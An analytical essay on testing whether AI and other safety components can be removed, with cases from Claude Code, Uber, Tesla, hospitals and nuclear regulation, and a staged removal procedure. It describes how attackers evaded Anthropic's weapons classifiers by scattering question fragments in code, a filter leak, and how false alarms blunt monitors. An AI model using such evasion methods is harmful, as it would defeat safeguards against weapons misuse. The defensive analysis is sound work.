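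Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and released them to a small group first. Its evaluations didn't pick up the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If the fault corrupted 1 answer in 200 and Claude recovered in nine cases out of ten, a benchmark score would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, even though some users would get plainly broken answers. Privacy controls also limited engineers' view of the conversations that users complained about.

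Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact search and accepted a slight loss of efficiency.

The engineers removed the workaround because they thought the original problem was gone, not because it added little to benchmark scores. Comparing scores with and without it would probably have shown almost no difference, since similar evaluations missed the damage after release. A targeted test might also have missed the damage. The workaround's stated purpose was to stop the software from dropping the top token, and a test of that alone could have passed while the other fault went unnoticed. The workaround also protected the quality of answers in general, so it was not a safety component in the usual sense.

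### A length limit in Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, one of which was a line added to the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so engineers told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing and released the line with the model on 16 April.

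While investigating the complaints, engineers ran more ablations on individual lines of the system prompt, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

A drop on one of many evaluations could be chance, and Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how large they were. Even with 1,000 tasks, two separate runs could differ by 3 points by chance. Chance is less likely here because the drop appeared in both models. Weak evidence was enough to justify removing the line anyway, since the only risk was longer answers.

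Another of the three changes is more like a removal. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so the model can refer back to it. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so that they would resume faster. This should have happened once per session, but a bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

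The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle, and few people would think to measure such sessions separately. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

The remaining change was a different problem, because Anthropic's tests had detected the drop in quality. In March, the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, accepting slightly worse test results in exchange for much shorter waits on most tasks. Many users thought the drop mattered more than Anthropic did, and the company reversed the change in April.

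Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. At first Anthropic could hardly tell them from normal variation in feedback. Specific, reproducible examples from users eventually allowed Anthropic to find the causes. The changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

This case concerns quality rather than safety, and it involved adding a length limit rather than removing a component. It is more relevant to how changes are tested than to the danger of removing safety components. An ablation with a broader set of evaluations revealed an effect that weeks of testing on a narrower set had missed.

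### Emergency braking in Uber's test cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes several layers of protection that Uber had removed or restricted.

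Volvo had built the car with a system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver does nothing. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British centre, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy.

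Uber had also restricted its own system's emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

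The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but the delay left only 0.2 seconds. The car hit her at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the braking delay alone would have helped only a little. Uber also limited how quickly deceleration could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within that limit, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. With the limit of 20 that Uber later adopted, it would have reduced the speed to between 20 and 25 mph. A test that removed only the delay would have missed much of the benefit of changing both.

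The human operator was meant to compensate for all of this. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made recording easier and the change let the company run more cars. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on a phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The board named this inattention the probable cause of the crash and estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

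Uber's crash record had given little warning. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. Another vehicle had hit Uber's car in 33 of them, and none of the 37 involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian.

By the rule of three, 50,000 trips without such a crash are still compatible with a rate as high as 6 in 100,000 trips. Even that limit may not have applied in March 2018, because trips with two people in the car don't measure the risk with only one. Uber's cameras inside the cars gave a better warning. The company seldom checked the recordings, but in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

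The board doesn't report that Uber had measured the average contribution of any of these layers. Uber's reasons were technical incompatibility, false alarms and the wish to run more cars. But each decision made the remaining layers more important. The operator was a weak backup because people pay less attention to software that rarely fails.

Uber reversed all three decisions after the crash. Its engineers changed the frequency of their radars so that Volvo's braking could stay on, which suggests that the incompatibility had been solvable. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the one-second delay. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so it's unclear whether false alarms would have increased at 45 mph.

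### Radar in Tesla's cars

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, so cameras alone would be safer. Tesla engineers had reportedly warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Both claims could be true if radar causes errors on most days but prevents a crash on the few days when the cameras can't see.

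The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating crashes in reduced visibility involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles equipped with the software and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. When Tesla started to phase out radar, it added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla told NHTSA that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

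These documents justify suspecting a link between the crashes and the removal of radar, but they contain no finding by the regulator that radar would have prevented the crashes. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The regulator considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of camera-only sensing. Electrek expects it to show that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but bases this on the title alone.

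In the letter, NHTSA also asks for any poor-visibility tests from before or after the 2021 change, which could show how Tesla judged the radar's contribution. It also asks about a 2024 update that turned a red warning yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking had made the system miss more hazards. In August, with the investigation still open, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers, including those on the radar document, the poor-visibility tests and false braking.

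Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the regulator closed this separate investigation on the day it sent the July letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard. False braking may therefore be a fairly mild failure, which would strengthen the case for tolerating some of it in return for fewer missed hazards. The closure doesn't show whether keeping radar would have meant more false braking but fewer missed hazards. Until Tesla's tests become public, outsiders can't tell whether it dropped radar based only on average performance or also checked performance in fog and glare.

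### Harmless removals and unnoticed failures

These cases became public because something went wrong or seemed to. A developer that removes a redundant filter and sees no ill effects has little reason to publish a postmortem, so it is impossible to tell from public incidents how often removals do harm.

Suppose developers make 1,000 removals, 1 in 100 does harm, and half of the harmful ones become public. The public then hears of five incidents. It would also hear of five if developers had made only 100 removals and 1 in 10 had done harm. Each removal is ten times as likely to do harm in the second case, but the number of public incidents is the same.

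OpenAI has published some of the data needed to estimate how often updates fail. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its account describes one rollback. If the sycophantic update was one of the five and the other four were harmless, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. That interval is too wide to be useful, and most of the updates probably didn't remove or weaken any protection.

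The same gap affects warning signs that people notice afterwards. Expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update seem important now, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Outsiders therefore can't judge how reliable such doubts are.

Harmful removals can also go unnoticed. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations. If a weakened filter let through one weapons request in a million, it wouldn't prompt many complaints, and the person who got the answer wouldn't report it. Even car crashes can be missing from the data. The regulator believes that limitations in Tesla's records may have led to under-reporting. The Office of Senator Markey argues in a letter that the most serious crashes may be especially likely to be missing, because they can destroy the equipment that sends Tesla the data.

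Published incident reports leave out most harmless removals and probably many of the rare, severe failures. One well-documented case is enough to show that good results on the usual measures don't guarantee safety. To estimate how often a removal looks acceptable on those measures but is unsafe, researchers would need a record of every removal, including the uneventful ones, and enough follow-up to detect a rare failure.

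## When removal is justified and how to test it

Safety components have drawbacks, and some make a system less safe. Keeping every component is therefore not always the cautious choice, though published incidents can make it look like one.

Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the safe ones. Each day it raises 90 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 1,100 is real.

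Checking all the alarms at one minute each would take about 209 people working eight-hour shifts. If the company can check only 1,000 alarms a day and picks them at random, its staff will find about one dangerous request a day. The monitor's rare-case coverage is 90% on a test set, but staff would respond to only about 1% of the dangerous requests.

A filter with the same error rates would need no reviewers, but it would block about 1,100 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stopped. Blocking that many is justified if the dangerous requests are for nerve-agent recipes, but if they are for crude insults, the developer should probably remove the filter.

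The monitor raises so many false alarms because dangerous requests are rare, not because it is especially bad. For one alarm in ten to be real, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 8 in a million.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear mostly false alarms tend to stop responding, a problem that hospitals call alarm fatigue. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), a warning from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, cites an estimate that 85 to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical intervention. Staff react by turning alarms down, switching them off or setting unsafe limits. The commission had received reports of 98 alarm-related events in three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Someone had wrongly turned off an alarm signal in 36 of the events, and the alarm system was missing or inadequate in 30. Patients evidently die from both problems, but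 reporting is voluntary, so these counts can't show how common either one is.

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund et al., 2026) reviewed 13 studies, in one of which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review accepted studies regardless of their quality, and much of the evidence is self-reported. Still, the false alarm rate in the example above is 99.9%, higher than the top of the hospital range, and it would be surprising if people reviewing AI alerts stayed attentive under those conditions.

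Removing alarms can help. At Boston Medical Center, alarms for insignificant events competed with alarms for life-threatening ones, according to PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*. A team reviewed the alarm data, listed changes it considered safe and tried them for six weeks. Audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967. *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (Linson, 2014) reports that the hospital also upgraded warnings about dangerous heart rhythms to crisis alarms, which require immediate action.

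Rizzo, in *BMC Pilot Program Achieves 89% Alarm Reduction in Alarm Rates*, reports no adverse events and half as many code blue alerts, the emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing has stopped. The six-week pilot was too short to rule out a rare disaster, and one unit may have so few code blues that the drop was due to chance. But the team chose which alarms to remove based on what each one signalled, which is much safer than removing the ones that seldom matter.

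### How added safeguards can backfire

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards could make the sites less secure.

An added part can disable the parts it was meant to back up. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, also destroy the other engines. Suppose each engine fails on 1 flight in 1,000, and the aircraft can fly on any one engine. It loses all power on about 10 flights in 10,000 with one engine, 8 with two and 12 with three. The second engine makes the aircraft safer, but the third adds more danger than it removes. Sagan says Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines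 for the 777.

People also take less care when they believe others will catch their mistakes. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Its switches were apparently upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in the reviews.

Finally, a backup can encourage people to take risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, four managers at the company that made its boosters initially supported postponing the launch because of the cold. The cold weakened both seals in the booster joint, but in Sagan's account, the managers changed their minds when an official reminded them that the joint had a second seal.

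Norman adds that dedicated workers will get around any safeguard that gets in their way, for example by propping open a locked door. An overcautious filter could similarly drive users to a less protected product.

The people who maintain safety software and review its alerts might become careless because it has a backup. Managers might also approve a riskier model because four layers of protection surround it.

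Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's warning was not enough to show that sites should avoid hiring guards. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then the most effective force, at 84%, and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards. If the reduction is only 5%, the force quickly becomes almost 100% effective as guards are added.

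No public data existed on the true figure, so Bunn proposed measuring it in mock attacks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. In the simulation, shared failures made security worse as guards were added. Shirking wasted effort and aggravated the shared failures. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a shared failure. Ghaffarzadegan also had to assume how strong each effect was, so the simulation can't replace Bunn's mock attacks.

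A team therefore needs to test a component for harm as well as benefit, rather than keep it on the assumption that it can't do harm.

### Replacing a component

A developer who finds a component's drawbacks too great may be able to replace it with a better version. Anthropic did this with its weapons filters.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an early prototype resisted attackers well but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. If the only choice had been between that prototype and no filter, Anthropic would have had a strong case for removing it. Instead, Anthropic built a version that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. That version covered only chemical weapons. When the improved method covered the prototype's wider range of subjects, it refused about 1.74% of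 traffic, so that figure is the fairer one to compare with 44%.

The researchers also measured what share of a sample of the attackers' prompts succeeded as they added defences. The rate was about 16% with no safety training, 14% with it, 2% after adding a filter on prompts, and 0.5% after also adding a filter on answers. The filter on answers lowered the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, but it stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the other defences.

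A year later, Cunningham and colleagues dropped this separate filter on answers, but only after building a single filter that reads the prompt and the answer together. Attackers had learned to get past the old pair of filters, for example by scattering the pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and having the model reassemble them. The table compares the old filters with three successors. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the target questions.

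| System | Computing cost, relative to old filters | Serious weaknesses found | Attackers' queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters on prompts and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a cheap first check | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a first check on activations | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

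If the old filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 paper, the final system adds less than 1%. The evidence that it is also harder to attack is weaker. At the old filters' rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed three or four serious weaknesses, so finding only one could be luck. Refusals also fell by less than the drop Cunningham and colleagues cite, from 0.38% in the earlier paper to 0.05% in theirs. In their own comparison, the old filters refused only 0.073%. Even so, nothing in these results suggests that Anthropic gave up protection to save money.

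The final system builds on Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, who tested monitors that reuse the model's own computation. One was a simple check on the model's activations, with an illustrative cost of 0.1% of the model's. It outperformed a separate classifier that cost 2%. Another retrained only the last layer of the model, for about 4%, and did about as well as a separate classifier that cost 25%. (Anthropic keeps the exact costs confidential.)

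Cunningham, Peng and colleagues scored these monitors in a way that would suit most decisions about removal. An ordinary AUC averages the share of attacks caught over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, but nine-tenths of that range is above 10%, where hardly any product could operate. Their score therefore covers only rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives rates below 1% as much weight as rates above it. A very large service would need to test at even lower rates, since a rate of 0.1% produces the 100,000 daily false alarms in the example above.

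They also found that averaging can hide harmful content within a single prompt. One monitor averaged the model's activations over the whole prompt and did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. A better monitor kept a running average of recent tokens' scores and used its highest value. Suppose 20 harmful tokens in a prompt of 10,000 each score 0.9, and the rest score 0.01. The whole-prompt average is only 0.012, but the running average rises to almost 0.9.

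Nobody had yet attacked these low-compute monitors directly. A two-stage system also gives attackers a new target, because a prompt that fools the first check never reaches the stronger one. Cunningham and colleagues later had attackers work against a complete two-stage system, so their test is better evidence that low-compute checks can be safe.

A team choosing a replacement should compare how well the candidates prevent the harm the old component was meant to stop. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made with NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis ranks filters by their average score across three general test sets, but advises buyers with high-stakes uses to give more weight to the share of harmful content a filter catches in their own field. Sometimes a team can keep the original component and run it only where it matters, as SafeStart does with a model's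 experts.

### The burden of proof

Anyone can defend a component by saying it might prevent some rare disaster that no test has covered. No test can cover everything, so a team that accepted this defence could never remove anything. Its system would become slower and more complicated every year and run into the problems Sagan described.

A defender should therefore have to name a failure that the component prevents, explain how it prevents it, and accept a test designed to provoke that failure. For example, a defender could say that a filter stops requests for nerve-agent recipes in Swahili because it translates them before checking them and the other filters don't. A team can test that claim within days. If the system blocks these requests equally well without the filter, the defender has to give a different reason for keeping it or accept its removal.

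This rule will sometimes allow a harmful removal. Anthropic's engineers didn't know about the deeper fault that their workaround in Claude was masking, so they could not have named it. A developer can limit the damage from such surprises by removing components gradually and keeping them ready to restore. It doesn't have to keep every component permanently, but it can keep at least two independent protections against the worst harms, even if tests suggest that one is enough.

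### Relaxing requirements at nuclear plants

American nuclear regulation follows a similar policy. In 1996, the operator of the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, asked to apply lighter quality checks to equipment that had little effect on safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed the next year, but other rules still applied to the same equipment and used up much of the saving. In 2001, the Commission exempted the plant from many of those rules too. Its 2004 rule, *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (10 CFR 50.69), gave other plants a similar option.

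Under the rule, a plant sorts its equipment by safety significance, partly using importance measures. It can then drop certain special requirements for equipment in the low-significance group, such as extra testing and quality paperwork, but the equipment stays in place. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it did not intend the rule to let plants remove equipment that their design requires.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* sets several conditions for dropping requirements on a nuclear plant's equipment. The plant must maintain defence in depth, so that safety never depends entirely on one element. Any increase in the risk of reactor damage or a large release of radioactive material must be small. The plant must assess whole systems rather than pick out convenient parts. A panel of experts decides on the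 categories, and the plant must record its reasons before it drops any requirement. It must also keep testing the equipment and review its decisions at least once every two refuelling outages.

The commission requires defence in depth because some uncertainties can't be quantified, however good the risk model is. This reasoning applies even more to AI developers, who have much less operating experience to learn from.

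The rule also suggests an option between keeping a component as it is and removing it. A developer could leave a filter running but retrain it less often, as long as regular tests show that it still works. If retraining it less often turns out to be a mistake, the filter is still in place. AI developers would need to review such decisions far more often than nuclear plants do, probably with every new model.

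### A removal procedure

Component C is an example of how a team could test a removal. It was the only protection against ten rare, severe requests in a benchmark of 10,000, and its average contribution was 0.08 points.

The team first writes down C's purpose, which is to block requests for help making nerve agents. It should ask the people who built C what it does and read C's recent alerts, because a component may have come to serve other purposes since its release.

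Next, before running the test, the team must decide how much protection it is willing to lose in each severe slice. Otherwise, it will be tempted to accept whatever loss it finds. *Constitutional Classifiers* took a similar approach to false alarms. It set limits on the false positive rate, such as a rise of at most 0.5% on a set of longer conversations, and then looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. A removal test can instead set the minimum coverage first and then look for the cheapest system that achieves it.

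The team then collects severe test cases. If it will accept a loss of up to 2 percentage points on nerve-agent requests, then by the rule of three it needs about 150 varied requests with no losses to show that the loss is below that limit. Some of them should be attempts to evade the components that would remain. Bunn wanted independent teams to design the exercises for nuclear guards, because guards were unlikely to take their own shirking seriously. For the same reason, the people who want to remove C shouldn't write the test alone.

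The team runs the same 150 requests with and without C on the complete product, because testing the classifier alone can miss faults in the software around it. While outsiders were trying to get past Anthropic's prototype, one such fault let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. The system handles about 135 of the 150 requests safely with C and about 15 without it. That loss of 80 percentage points far exceeds the limit of 2, so the team keeps C unless it can find a replacement. The team would probably have known this after the first dozen requests, since it takes far fewer cases to reveal a large loss than to rule out a small one.

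If monitor B catches the same requests, this test will show no loss from removing C, so the team must also run the requests with both B and C removed. Removing both again produces a loss of 80 points, so the team can remove either one but not both, and it should record that the remaining one is now essential. Because a nerve agent could cause such serious harm, the team might reasonably keep both.

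If the team decides to rely on B, it can let C run for a while without acting, while still recording what it would have flagged or blocked for people to review. Cunningham and colleagues tested their new filter this way on a month of real traffic. This is safe with a new filter because the existing protection stays in place, but doing it with an existing filter exposes people to anything that filter would have stopped. A safer way is to let C keep blocking and privately run the blocked requests through the rest of the system to see whether it would have produced a dangerous answer.

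The reviewers have to read enough records to find real alarms, which may be rare. If C's alarms were like those in the opening example, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no real ones about 41% of the time, and the team might conclude that C catches nothing. The reviewers would need to read about 3,300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Starting with the alarms that C scored highest would usually be quicker.

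If the results are still good, the team withdraws C in stages, perhaps from 1% of accounts, then 10%, then all of them. It should do this by account rather than by request, because if C were off for a random 1% of requests, an attacker who sent the same request 100 times would have a 63% chance of finding C off at least once. Attackers can also open many accounts, so it is better to start with customers whose identity the company has checked.

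Before the first stage, the team writes down what will make it restore C. One confirmed severe failure that C would have stopped should be enough, and so should a breakdown of B. Because misuse seldom leads to complaints, C should keep recording on the accounts where it no longer acts. The team also has to keep C up to date so that it still works if needed again. The developer therefore saves little computing until the end.

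### Training stages

Parts of this procedure don't work for training stages. A team can still state the stage's job, collect severe cases and set a limit on the loss. But comparing the system with and without the stage means training a second model. The team also needs several answers to each prompt, and ideally more than one training run, to separate the effect of the stage from chance.

To test removing overlapping stages together, a developer needs another model for each combination. They could run these tests on small models first, but protection that a small model doesn't need may still matter in a large one.

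A training stage produces no verdicts of its own, so it can't be run in a mode that only records them. The nearest substitute is to compare models trained with and without the stage in a deployment simulation before release.

The developer can release the new model in stages and keep the old one ready in case it needs to switch back. But switching back also loses every other improvement in the new model. A developer that publishes the new model's weights can't recall them, so it has to find any severe loss of protection before release.
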